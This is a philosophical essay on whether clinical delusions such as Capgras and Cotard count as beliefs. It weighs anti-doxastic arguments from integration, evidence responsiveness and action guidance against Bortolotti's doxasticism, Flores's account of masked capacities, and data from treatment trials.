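# Delusions and the Criteria for Belief

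## What clinical delusions are and what theories of belief require

Delusions are a symptom of schizophrenia, dementia and delusional disorder, and sometimes accompany depression. A person with a delusion sincerely reports a conviction that persists despite strong evidence against it and that others in the person's community do not share. Psychiatrists usually call these convictions beliefs, but some philosophers think they are instead another kind of mental state.

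In late 2004 a woman known as LU told hospital staff that she was dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) quotes McKay and Cipolotti's 2007 report on her. LU was adamant that she had died two weeks earlier, around the time of her admission. She was tearful and very anxious to learn whether the hospital was heaven. When her examiners asked how she had died, she said she didn't know, but she had come in with flu and maybe had died of that.

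LU's distress and her question about heaven suggest that she believed she was dead. Yet she was answering questions at the time, and she apparently knew that the dead do not do this. The philosopher Noordhof recounts in *Delusion and Doxasticism* that she slowly gave up the idea after someone pointed out that the dead people she had come across did not move or talk. Doxasticism is the view that delusions are beliefs, and anti-doxasticism denies it. The two sides disagree partly about the facts of cases like LU's and partly about what a state of mind must be like to count as a belief, which more facts about LU will not settle.

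### The clinical definition

The usual starting point is the glossary of the DSM-5 (2013), the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It defines a delusion as a false belief that rests on incorrect inference about external reality, and that the person holds firmly even though nearly everyone disagrees and there is "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". The glossary exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as an article of religious faith. Two people could therefore hold equally ill-supported convictions with equal firmness, and a clinician who followed the glossary would diagnose a delusion only in the one whose culture or subculture does not ordinarily accept the belief.

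In 2007 the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart raised five doubts about this wording. A delusion might be true. A man who believes without good reason that his wife is unfaithful may be deluded even if she is. A delusion might not come from inference. It might not concern external reality, since some patients say that they have no bodily organs or that other people put thoughts into their minds. A whole community might share it. And it might not be a belief, but something the patient imagines and mistakes for one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds Ross and McKay's 2017 objection that the exemption for shared beliefs has no theoretical basis. It is unclear why a belief should not count as a delusion just because other people share it.

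Elsewhere the DSM-5 describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", which drops the requirement of falsity. *What are delusions?*, by López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro, quotes the same phrase from the manual's 2022 text. Both versions call delusions beliefs, but a diagnostic manual can stipulate that without showing it to be true. It is safer to define a delusion as a sincerely reported conviction that persists against strong evidence and that the community does not share, where "conviction" means only the assurance with which the patient speaks. This definition avoids four of Coltheart's doubts. It keeps the community clause because clinicians do use that criterion, so it still rules out delusions that a whole group shares.

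### Kinds of delusion

Someone with a delusion of persecution is convinced that others intend to harm them. One patient, Payne, wrote in 1992 that alien beings had taken over her body as part of a conspiracy against the world, and that only she was aware of them. Erotomania is the conviction that another person, typically of higher status, is in love with the patient. Jordan and colleagues described a woman in 2006 who believed that the licence plates of cars from a certain state contained messages from the man she thought loved her. Someone with delusional jealousy is convinced that their partner is unfaithful. Capgras delusion is the conviction that an impostor who looks the same has replaced a familiar person, usually a spouse or close relative. Patients with Cotard delusion, such as LU, say that they are dead, are disembodied or no longer exist.

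A monothematic delusion concerns a single topic, and the patient may have no other unusual convictions. A polythematic delusion extends over several topics, often connected, and affects how the patient interprets most events. Delusions of persecution are the standard polythematic example. Clinical records suggest that most Capgras patients have other delusions, although philosophers usually class Capgras, like Cotard, as monothematic. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) reports 34 clear cases from the records of a mental health service in North London. In 25 of them (73.5%), the patient had other delusions. An earlier South London study of 84 cases gave a similar result. Psychiatric records may under-represent patients whose Capgras delusion followed a brain injury, so Capgras without other delusions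 could be more common than these figures suggest. Much of the philosophy relies on patients with one strange conviction and an otherwise ordinary mind, but they seem to be a minority of the Capgras patients psychiatrists see.

Delusions can also be circumscribed or elaborated. A circumscribed delusion leads to few related thoughts and has little effect on behaviour, as with a man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife but shows no concern for her and does not look for her. A delusion is elaborated if the patient forms other convictions around it. *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes an 84-year-old who demanded to see his wife's identity card and threatened to report her to the police. Both men would say much the same about their wives, but the first hardly seems to believe it, while the second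 very much seems to. Monothematic delusions tend to be circumscribed and polythematic ones elaborated.

### How an abnormal experience may lead to Capgras delusion

The best-known explanation of any delusion is the one for Capgras. On an influential model, people recognise faces by two routes. One identifies the face consciously, and the other produces an emotional response to familiar people, which researchers can measure as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. People with acquired prosopagnosia, a loss of face recognition caused by brain damage, have trouble consciously telling familiar faces from strange ones, yet researchers found that their skin still responded to the familiar ones. Ellis and Young proposed in 1990 that Capgras patients have the opposite problem, in which they identify the face correctly but lack the emotional response. Ellis, Young and colleagues tested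 the prediction that such patients would respond weakly to familiar faces in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997), and Currell and colleagues describe the prediction as confirmed.

Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, reported a patient, DS, whose skin response was no larger for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones. DS called his parents impostors when he saw them but not when he spoke to them on the telephone, as one would expect if the fault lay in his emotional response to the sight of them. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that the patient sees a man with exactly his father's features but feels none of the usual warmth, and that perhaps he can make sense of this only by concluding that the man is an impostor. This would also explain why the delusion tends to involve close relatives, since people do not expect to feel such warmth at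 the sight of anyone else.

Researchers disagree about whether the experience is enough to explain the delusion. One-factor theorists, who follow the psychologist Brendan Maher, hold that the delusion is a fairly normal response to a very abnormal experience. Their critics point out that some people with the same kind of brain damage, and presumably the same experience, never develop the delusion. Two-factor theorists therefore add a second abnormality, in how the person evaluates hypotheses. Some of them think it affects whether the patient adopts the impostor idea in the first place. Coltheart and colleagues argued in 2010 that adopting the idea may be reasonable given the experience, and that the abnormality lies in failing to drop it afterwards. Recent defenders of the one-factor view reply that people with delusions reason within the normal range, so no second abnormality is needed to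 explain the delusion.

Some cases do not fit either version. In 7 of the 34 London cases, the supposed impostor had replaced someone who was neither a partner nor a relative, and in one of these the people replaced were "the population of Great Britain". The patient in Capgras and Reboul-Lachaux's original case report thought that impostors had replaced the residents of Paris. A missing feeling of familiarity cannot explain the belief that strangers have been replaced. Some researchers, including the philosopher John Campbell, say instead that the conviction comes first and changes the experience.

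Some researchers extend the account to Cotard delusion, where the loss of feeling may spread to the patient's whole surroundings. LU said that kissing her boyfriend felt strange, though one remark is weak evidence. Even a complete causal explanation would not settle whether her state was a belief, because an odd feeling could lead someone either to believe a strange thing or to imagine it and mistake the imagining for a belief.

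### Four theories of belief

Believing, wanting and imagining are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a claim. People can have different attitudes to the same claim, as when one person believes that it is raining and another only imagines it. The question about LU is which attitude she had to the claim that she was dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) says that to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case or regard it as true. This does not settle LU's case, because it is unclear whether she really took herself to be dead. A more definite account has to come from a theory of belief, and there are four main ones.

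Interpretationists start from the way people make sense of each other. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. An observer who attributes that desire and that belief to her can understand and predict what she does. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and on his view, having a belief is just behaving in a pattern that such attributions capture. The attributions only work if Sydney is more or less rational, so the theory includes a standard of rationality. In the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's formulation, which López-Silva and colleagues set out, a belief must have content that can be true or false, respond to evidence, fit with the person's other attitudes and guide action. People often fall short of this standard. An interpretationist can lower it to accommodate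 them, but Noordhof objects that it then becomes unclear when anyone may attribute a belief.

Functionalists identify a belief by its functional role, the pattern of causes and effects that the state has within a mind. What it is made of does not matter, just as a hard drive may be plastic or steel so long as it does the right things in a computer. Mandelbaum and Ballarini divide the role into input, output and internal conditions, and these correspond to the features over which people argue in the case of delusions:

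- Evidence responsiveness is a state's tendency, or capacity, to change when the evidence bearing on it changes. Sydney came to think that there was beer because she saw it there, and she will stop thinking so if she finds the shelf empty.
- Action guidance is a state's tendency to produce behaviour that would make sense if its content were true, given what the person wants. Sydney walks to the fridge.
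- Integration is the degree to which a state is consistent with the person's other beliefs and takes part in inference with them. Sydney concludes that she need not go to the shop.

Functionalists usually say that a belief *typically* has these causes and effects, so a state can lack some of them and still be a belief. Suppose that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge but stays on the sofa because she has broken her leg. Her brother also stays on the sofa, but he is only imagining a beer in the fridge. Noordhof says that Sydney is in excusing conditions, circumstances that stop a real belief from having its usual effects, whereas her brother's state never had that role. A patient who does not act on a delusion might be in either position, and the inaction alone does not show which.

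Dispositionalists define belief by a person's tendencies. In the older form of the theory, to believe something was to be disposed to act as though it were true. However, people do not always act on their beliefs. Someone who believes it will rain may leave the umbrella at home because he likes getting wet, and a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong would have taken care not to show it. Eric Schwitzgebel and other recent dispositionalists therefore also count tendencies to feel and think. The Muscovite disapproves in silence, and Sydney would be surprised by an empty fridge. The tendencies that typically go with a belief make up its dispositional profile. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. A person can be introverted in some respects and not in others, and he allows that someone may likewise match a belief's profile only in part. Unlike most functionalists,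 dispositionalists define a belief by what it leads to and not by what caused it, so a conviction with a peculiar origin, such as a missing response to a face, can still be a belief.

Representationalists think that belief requires more than these tendencies. In the central cases, a person who believes a claim has a representation of it stored in the mind and uses it in reasoning and planning. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a perfectly competent American tax lawyer. A dispositionalist can conclude from this alone that Rudolfo believes that tax returns are due in April, but a representationalist will first want to know how his mind works.

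Noordhof argues that representationalism cannot settle whether delusions are beliefs, and he seems to be right. On this theory, whether LU has the belief depends on whether the sentence "I am dead" is in LU's store of beliefs. But someone who merely imagines being dead also has a representation with that content. A representation is a belief because of how the mind uses it, and to describe that use is to describe a functional role. The theories overlap in other places too (Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist), so a philosopher's choice among the four does not determine whether LU's delusion is a belief.

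### Conditions for belief and norms for good belief

A more important choice, which arises for all four theories, is whether to treat a requirement on belief as a norm or as a constitutive condition. A norm is a standard that a belief ought to meet but may violate, while a constitutive condition is one that a state must meet to be a belief at all. Suppose a man is sure that his train leaves at nine, although he has seen the new timetable, which gives 8.40. He sets off at 8.45 and misses it. He ought to have changed his mind, but his failure to do so doesn't show that he never believed the train left at nine, since that belief is why he was late. Responding to the timetable is here a norm that his belief violates. A novelist who has seen the same timetable and imagines a nine o'clock train for a story has made no mistake. Her state differs in kind from his, and an account of that difference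 would give a constitutive condition of belief.

The two are easy to confuse because norms also help to tell attitudes apart. Normativists hold that belief is by its nature open to a certain kind of criticism. Shah and Velleman, for example, argued in 2005 that to conceive of an attitude as a belief is to conceive of it as correct only if its content is true. The man's state is open to that criticism, unlike the novelist's. But an attitude can be subject to a norm without meeting it. For the normativist, a false or unjustified belief is defective but still a belief, much as a heart that pumps badly is still a heart.

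Evidence responsiveness, integration and action guidance, the three features in dispute over delusions, can each be read as a condition that a state must meet to be a belief or as a norm that beliefs should meet. If evidence responsiveness is a condition, a state that no evidence can move is not a belief, however sincerely the patient reports it. If it is a norm, such a state can still be a belief, though a defective one. Two philosophers can therefore agree on everything that a patient says and does and still disagree about whether the patient has a belief. If the conditions are strict, superstition, prejudice and many stubborn everyday opinions don't count as beliefs either. If they are very loose, the notion of belief may no longer be of much theoretical use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns in its entry on delusion.

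Grace Helton and Carolina Flores take a position in between. They hold that a believer must have the *capacity* to revise the belief rationally, though other things, such as the wish to protect one's picture of oneself, may keep the capacity from showing. A state that could not respond to evidence would fail this condition, but the condition requires much less than actual revision. It also changes what counts as evidence about a patient. LU's resistance to the obvious is what matters on the strict reading, but on the capacity reading it matters more that she gave way when someone reminded her how the dead behave.

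## Three arguments that delusions are not beliefs

Anti-doxasticists usually argue that a state must be integrated, responsive to evidence and action-guiding to be a belief, and that delusions do not meet these conditions. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono 2015) sets out the arguments about evidence and action premise by premise, and the argument about integration can be set out the same way.

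The argument from integration:

1. A state is a belief only if it is largely consistent with the person's other beliefs and takes part in inference with them.
2. Delusions clash with the patient's other beliefs and take no part in inference with them.
3. Therefore, delusions are not beliefs.

The argument from evidence responsiveness:

1. A state is a belief only if it responds to evidence.
2. Delusions do not respond to evidence.
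3. Therefore, delusions are not beliefs.

The argument from action guidance:

1. A state is a belief only if it guides action.
2. Delusions do not guide action.
3. Therefore, delusions are not beliefs.

Each argument combines a philosophical claim about what any belief must do with a clinical claim about what delusions do. Doxasticists can deny either claim. Most have denied the one about belief, on the ground that many ordinary beliefs fail the same tests. But the clinical claims also need checking. If only some delusions fail to respond to evidence, the argument shows only that those delusions are not beliefs. Both claims must also use the key words in the same sense. It may be plausible that a believer must be *able* to respond to evidence, but the observation that patients usually *don't* respond does not show that they can't.

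The claim that delusions do not guide action is false of delusions in general, since some patients move city or give up their studies because of a delusion, but it may be true of particular patients. Bortolotti and Miyazono also point out that influential anti-doxasticists combine the arguments. A state might still count as a belief if it resists evidence or if the person never acts on it, but a state with both features lacks much of the functional role of belief.

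### Contradictions and delusional systems

In 2000 Breen and colleagues described a woman who said that her husband was dead and cremated, and that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. One would expect someone who believed both things to notice the conflict and give one of them up. An anti-doxasticist can explain why she did not by saying that her claim about the hospital was not a belief, and so did not interact with her belief that he was dead.

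However, the contradiction alone counts equally against her believing either claim, and she presumably did believe that her husband was dead. To show that she didn't believe the claim about the hospital, we would need to know how it affected what else she said and did, such as whether she asked to visit him. People often hold inconsistent beliefs because they never think of the two together. This explanation is harder to accept in her case, since both claims are so obviously about whether the same man is alive. Her case is probably about as strong as any the anti-doxasticist will find.

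Other delusions have many internal connections. The woman who found messages in licence plates could also explain why the man she believed loved her never came. According to the case report quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she believed that he was pursuing her but that her family, classmates and neighbours were plotting to keep them apart. Payne, who thought that alien beings had removed her from her body, said that they had left an alien in it to act like her and were doing the same to other people, who were unaware of it. In both cases, one part of the delusion explains why the expected evidence for another part is missing.

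An anti-doxasticist can reply that a novel is coherent too. Integration requires a state to fit the person's other beliefs, and a delusion could be internally coherent but unconnected to them. This may be true of some delusions, but not of many persecutory ones. In *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety*, the clinical psychologist Freeman (2026) describes "blocking beliefs", with which patients explain why nobody has harmed them yet. A man who gets home safely may conclude that his persecutors are tricking him into lowering his defences, or that they have a long-term plan. He draws this conclusion by combining the delusion with something he plainly believes, that nobody attacked him today, so his delusion does take part in inference with his other beliefs.

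Even a patient with a narrow delusion can reason from it when challenged. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores, 2021) quotes a patient who claimed that his own hand belonged to his doctor. When the doctor asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, he replied that a hand is the extremity of an arm, so a man with three arms must have three hands. The reasoning is valid, but it explains the third hand by assuming a third arm, which is also absurd.

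The clinical claim about integration is therefore false for elaborated delusions, which Flores associates mainly with schizophrenia and related disorders. It is closer to the truth for the circumscribed delusions that tend to follow localised brain damage, so the argument might work for some of those, but not for delusions in general.

### Evidence that does not move the patient

The clinical claim about evidence has better support. Bortolotti and Miyazono cite a woman with erotomania who spoke on the telephone to the man she thought was in love with her. He told her that he was not and that he could barely remember her, but she went on believing that he loved her and intended to propose. They also cite a young woman with Cotard delusion who granted that dead people do not usually move or talk and that she did both, but still held that she was dead.

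LU, by contrast, gave up her delusion after much the same admission. When her examiners asked how she knew that her grandmother was dead, she said that her grandmother had been motionless, with her eyes closed. LU then became less sure that she herself was dead, and within a week of the assessment the delusion seemed to have gone. She was in hospital and could have recovered for other reasons, but her doubts did follow the question. Flores also cites a 2001 study of patients with schizophrenia whose conviction varied over a single day and tended to be lower when they had been with other people.

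It is also sometimes unclear what would count as evidence against a delusion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the objection that some delusions are unfalsifiable in practice. Freeman mentions patients who feel that something is hitting them when nobody is there and attribute it to black magic. They cannot test this by going out and seeing whether anyone attacks them. A patient who keeps such a delusion has not necessarily ignored any evidence, because there may have been very little evidence against it.

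Even so, philosophers on both sides have mostly agreed that delusions do not respond to evidence. Anti-doxasticists conclude from this that delusions are not beliefs. Doxasticists such as Bortolotti hold that delusions are beliefs, and so conclude that a belief need not respond to evidence. Flores disagrees with both sides and thinks that delusions do respond to evidence.

### Missing and masked capacities

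Flores distinguishes between lacking a capacity and having one that something masks. A person who can run ten kilometres in under forty minutes won't do so on every run, or even on most. They have the capacity because they would succeed in suitable conditions, such as when rested, uninjured and trying hard. Likewise, Flores counts a person's attitude to a claim as evidence-responsive if the person has the capacity to respond rationally to evidence bearing on the claim. They have this capacity if they would change the attitude in a way the evidence permits, were they to receive the evidence with nothing in their mind interfering. Exhaustion, bias or a strong wish to keep the belief can mask the capacity, perhaps most of the time.

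Two patients could then respond in the same way to being told they are wrong, even though one lacks the capacity and the other has it but it is masked. The erotomanic woman's behavior after the telephone call does not show which kind of patient she was.

Flores describes several likely masks. In Capgras delusion, the usual feeling is missing each time the patient looks at his wife, so he keeps getting what seems like fresh evidence that she is an impostor. Patients also have a motive to keep their delusions, because giving one up means admitting that something has gone badly wrong with their mind. Biases in reasoning are another likely mask. The psychologist Todd Woodward and his collaborators found that people with schizophrenia revise strongly held beliefs less than other people do when the evidence goes against them, even on topics unrelated to any delusion. Flores denies that this shows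 a missing capacity, because the same people do revise their beliefs to some extent and respond to *supporting* evidence as well as anyone. They also tend to find a wide range of explanations plausible, which would make it easier to explain unwelcome evidence away.

The way patients deal with evidence gives Flores some positive support. J.K., another patient with Cotard delusion, told her examiners that she could feel her heart beat, and that since she was dead this was clearly no evidence that she was alive. She agreed that the examiners would not feel their hearts beat if they were dead, but said that her own case was unique. So she knew what a heartbeat normally shows and made an exception for herself, much as someone certain of having seen a miracle makes an exception to the laws of nature. A patient who claimed to have two families said that he would find the story extremely hard to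 believe if someone else told it. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang recalls that while she had Cotard delusion she avoided evidence of being alive, because it pointed to her insanity. Flores argues that Wang would have had no reason to avoid this evidence if no evidence could have changed her mind.

This support is moderate at best. Flores infers a capacity to revise from the patient's remark about his two families, relying on Gilbert Ryle's idea that judging a performance draws on the same skill as giving one. Yet a football commentator can recognise a good pass that he could never have made. Flores concedes that avoiding evidence may show only that it would have brought the person part of the way to revising the delusion. She also argues that patients who recover respond to evidence normally, and that they are unlikely to have lost the capacity during the illness and then regained it. But people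 sometimes lose an ability and regain it, as with speech after a minor stroke.

A man known as HS is a more persuasive case. A stroke had left him paralysed on one side, and at first he failed to acknowledge the paralysis. By the time of the interview he knew that he couldn't walk, but he still felt that he could get up and do something, and had to tell himself "no I can't". Since HS could overrule this misleading feeling, a Capgras patient might be able to do the same, though it would take constant effort.

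If Flores is right, the argument from evidence responsiveness fails on either reading of "responsiveness". If responding to evidence means actually revising one's view, then delusions are largely unresponsive, but requiring responsiveness of beliefs would exclude many ordinary ones. If it means having the capacity to revise, which is the condition on belief that Flores defends in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, then delusions seem to be responsive after all.

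One might object that Flores relies on a limited number of examples. She accepts that her argument is inductive, and says that her opponents should produce a delusion that evidence could not move under any conditions. I think a more serious worry is that if one can always explain a patient's resistance to evidence by pointing to a mask, no amount of resistance would show that the capacity to respond was missing. Distinguishing a masked capacity from a missing one is informative only if patients do change their minds once the masks are weaker, which treatment trials can partly test.

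### What happens to conviction in treatment trials

In cognitive behavioural therapy for delusions, a therapist helps the patient to collect and assess evidence about the delusion. Flores argues that when this works, the best explanation is that the patient could respond to evidence all along. The standard therapy has only a small effect on delusions, with Cohen's *d* of about 0.3. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) Newer treatments aim to do better. Three studies of them asked patients to rate their conviction in a persecutory delusion from 0 to 100%:

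| Study | Patients | Conviction before and after treatment | Conviction before and after in the comparison group | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling Safe trial | 130 | 87.1% to 49.4% | 86.4% to 59.6% (befriending) | 10.7 points (*d* = 0.86) |
| First virtual reality experiment | 30 | 79.8% to 46.5% | 78.5% to 67.6% (exposure with safety behaviours kept) | 22.0 points (*d* = 1.3) |
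| THRIVE trial | 80 | 78.1% to 52.1% | 79.0% to 56.6% (relaxation) | 2.2 points (*d* = 0.13), not significant |

Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, studied patients who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60% conviction. The researchers randomly assigned 64 patients to the Feeling Safe Programme and 66 to befriending, in which the same psychologists chatted with them about everyday, unthreatening topics. Each treatment lasted six months, and assessors did not know which one a patient had received. Patients on the programme worked on problems such as worry, poor sleep and low confidence, and 88% also completed a module in which they dropped their usual precautions in situations they feared and looked at what happened.

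Conviction fell further on the programme than with befriending. The effect size of 0.86 probably makes the difference look bigger than it was. The researchers divided by the spread of scores at the start, which was narrow because only patients with high conviction could enter the study. Dividing by the spread at six months instead gives a *d* of about 0.34. By then, 50.8% of the patients on the programme doubted their delusion more than they believed it, against 34.9% of those who had befriending, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nor was the difference in average conviction at twelve months.

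Conviction also fell by 27 points in the befriending group, where nobody set out to test the delusion. Some of that fall may be ordinary fluctuation, since people who join a trial when their conviction is high tend to have lower conviction later. Regular time with a friendly person might also be mild evidence that the world is less hostile than it seems. One can credit the programme only with the additional fall of about 11 points, and some of that may be due to better sleep or less worry.

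The first virtual reality experiment isolated the effect of evidence better. *Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy* (Freeman, Lister and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea behind it. People with persecutory delusions often use safety behaviours, such as avoiding eye contact, keeping their distance or planning an escape. When nothing bad happens, they credit the precaution rather than the harmlessness of the people around them. In the experiment, 30 patients spent half an hour among computer-generated people in simulated train carriages and lifts. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to drop their safety behaviours and half to keep using them. Both groups met the same harmless crowd, but only those who dropped their precautions got good evidence that they were safe without them. Their conviction fell by 22 points more than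 the other group's, as one would expect if the delusion responds to evidence. However, the sample was small, the researchers took the ratings on the same day, and everyone knew which group each patient was in.

The larger THRIVE trial did not support this. Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 80 patients to four sessions of an automated version of the therapy or to relaxation exercises in virtual surroundings such as a beach or a forest. The relaxation sessions contained no virtual people, so they gave patients no new evidence about whether others meant them harm. Conviction fell almost as much with relaxation as with the therapy, and safety behaviours also fell in both groups. The trial had no untreated group, so the passage of time may explain some or all of the change. It was also too small to detect a modest difference between the treatments, and four sessions may have been too few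 to produce one.

All three studies count against the idea that delusions are fixed, since average conviction fell by at least 20 points in five of the six groups. Flores also needs evidence to have caused the fall, and the studies support that less strongly. The Feeling Safe trial and the small experiment favour her view, but the THRIVE trial does not. The two larger trials also excluded patients with organic syndromes, so they provide little evidence about Capgras delusion after a brain injury or the other narrow delusions that philosophers have relied on. The claim that delusions cannot respond to evidence is probably false of many persecutory delusions and unproven for the rest.

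### Delusions as empty speech acts

In 1991, the psychiatrist Germán Berrios drew the most extreme anti-doxastic conclusion, that delusions are empty speech acts. On his view, a patient who says "I am dead" utters a sentence that looks like a report of a belief but means nothing by it. The patient therefore makes no claim that could be believed, imagined or wanted to be true, so a delusion is not a propositional attitude of any kind. This would explain all three alleged failures. An utterance without meaning cannot contradict what the patient believes, there can be no evidence for or against it, and it gives the patient no reason to act.

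But patients defend their delusions and draw conclusions from them. Bortolotti and Miyazono note that people tend to defend the content of a delusion when challenged. J.K. reasoned that since she was dead, her heartbeat could not be a sign of life. LU asked whether the hospital was heaven, which would be a reasonable question if she had died. Neither could have reasoned this way from a sentence that meant nothing to her. Berrios could reply that these further remarks are also empty, but he would then have to say the same of more and more of what the patient says, including LU's remark that her grandmother's eyes were closed, which plainly had its ordinary meaning.

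The reply to Berrios shows that delusions have content, but not that patients believe it. A child who pretends the floor is lava will work out that she has to stay on the sofa, even though she doesn't believe there is any lava.

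## The doxastic account of delusions as irrational beliefs

Lisa Bortolotti thinks that patients believe their delusions. She defended this view in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) and answered the book's critics in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (2011). She accepts that delusions often fit badly with a patient's other beliefs, resist evidence and sometimes leave behaviour unchanged. But many ordinary beliefs have the same faults, and people usually still count them as beliefs. She argues that anti-doxasticists compare delusions with an idealised kind of belief that few actual beliefs resemble.

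Bortolotti's main target is the rationality constraint, the thesis that one can attribute beliefs to people only if they are rational to some extent. Davidson and Dennett both defended versions of it. In a later chapter, she quotes Dennett's remark that when people are not rational, the cases "defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire". If he is right, nobody can explain a patient's behavior by attributing a wildly irrational belief to the patient. Bortolotti thinks such explanations often succeed.

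### Three kinds of irrationality

In the book, Bortolotti distinguishes three ways a belief can be rational. They roughly match integration, evidence responsiveness and action guidance, except that she states them as norms that a belief may violate.

A belief is procedurally rational if it is well integrated with the person's other beliefs and attitudes. The woman who said that her husband was dead, and also that he was a patient in her hospital, violated this norm. In a review of *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, Barrett and Wright (2015) list superstitions, errors about probability and arbitrary reversals of preference as the ordinary counterparts that Bortolotti gives. A traveller may know that the number on a door cannot affect anyone's luck and still believe that room 13 is unlucky. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels describe the best-known error about probability,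 which comes from an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. Most of them judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The participants presumably knew that too, so their judgement clashed with something else they believed. Yet it would be odd to deny that they believed what they said about Linda. Reversals of preference are weaker support for Bortolotti, since a preference is not a belief.

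A belief is epistemically rational if the evidence supports it and the person responds to new evidence. Many ordinary beliefs don't meet this standard. Racial prejudice often persists despite many counterexamples. A scientist may dismiss evidence against her own theory that she would have accepted against a rival's. Many people also have what psychologists call positive illusions, which are beliefs about themselves that are more flattering than the evidence warrants and that persist when the evidence gets worse. Bortolotti compares these with delusions such as that of BX, a musician left quadriplegic by an accident. BX was convinced he was still in a happy relationship, although his partner had left him for someone else and refused to communicate with him. His belief was much further from the facts than the average person's opinion of their own talents, but it seems to have protected him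 from despair in a similar way.

The third norm, agential rationality, requires a person to be able to give good reasons for the belief and to act in a way that fits it. A patient who says the nurses are poisoning her but eats the food they bring fails the second requirement. Bortolotti's everyday example of the same failure is the hypocrite. She also appeals to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls aliefs, automatic reactions that can conflict with what a person thinks, as when someone trembles on a glass walkway despite knowing it is safe.

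The comparison with hypocrites is less convincing than the other two. Some hypocrites don't believe what they say, so they don't support Bortolotti's argument. She needs cases like the man who sincerely thinks it wrong to fly for pleasure but books a flight to Spain every summer. Such people are common, but we can usually see what outweighs their belief. This man wants to go to Spain. It is harder to see what outweighs a belief that the soup is poisoned when someone eats it anyway.

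### The continuity claim

Bortolotti concludes that delusions differ from ordinary irrational beliefs in degree of irrationality, not in kind. She imagines irrational beliefs on a line, with delusions towards the "very irrational" end. A belief's position depends on how many of the norms it violates and how far it departs from each.

Some convictions seem to fall in the middle of the line, as one would expect if it has no gap. Bortolotti gives the example of people who believe that aliens have abducted them. People can wake while their bodies are still paralysed, and some also see or hear things that are not there. Someone who has had this experience, and who belongs to a group that takes alien visits seriously, may well come to believe they were abducted. The belief is very strange, but it is not hard to understand how a person could arrive at it.

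Critics worried that the claim makes delusions sound trivial. Bortolotti replies that a jealous man and a man with delusional jealousy differ in important ways, but may not differ in the quality of their evidence, since both might suspect their wives for equally bad reasons. She thinks they differ in how well they live and get on with other people. This seems right for most patients, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that does not fit. Someone who has long believed he is a famous television broadcaster might become depressed, even suicidal, on learning that he has been ill, so he might be better off with the delusion.

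As Bortolotti and Miyazono note, doxasticists disagree about whether delusions are continuous with other beliefs. The handbook chapter *Delusion and Rationality* (2024) maintains that delusions are *abnormally* irrational beliefs, which violate both norms of evidence and norms of structural rationality, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together. "Abnormally irrational" could still mean only "much more irrational", in which case delusions would be continuous with other beliefs, as Bortolotti claims. The disagreement is about whether irrationality helps to distinguish delusions from other beliefs, as the chapter holds and Bortolotti denies. Sullivan-Bissett's *Irrationality* (2025) continues the comparison with everyday failings, surveying strange beliefs alongside implicit bias and akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement.

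### Why the argument needs a second half

According to Barrett and Wright, Bortolotti seems to think that she has defended doxasticism once she has shown that irrationality does not disqualify delusions. They object that this argument would be plainly invalid:

1. Delusions are irrational.
2. Many everyday beliefs are irrational.
3. Therefore, delusions are beliefs.

They are right about the logic. Many fears are irrational too, and the same reasoning would show that delusions are fears. But the comparison with everyday beliefs also supports a more limited argument, which is valid:

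1. If a certain fault prevented a state from being a belief, then everyday states with that fault would not be beliefs.
2. Some everyday states with that fault are beliefs.
3. Therefore, the fault does not prevent a state from being a belief.

Bortolotti calls this the double-standards objection. If it works for all three kinds of irrationality, it removes a premise from each of the three anti-doxastic arguments. For example, LU's walking and talking would not be enough to show that she didn't believe she was dead. But her state might still fail to be a belief for some other reason.

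An opponent can avoid the conclusion by denying the second premise, as the philosopher Maura Tumulty is tempted to do. According to Bortolotti, Tumulty holds that anyone, patient or not, who violates a norm important to a belief's dispositional profile does not fully have that belief. Tumulty therefore does not apply a double standard. Noordhof points out that some other anti-doxasticists would also deny that religious and superstitious convictions are beliefs.

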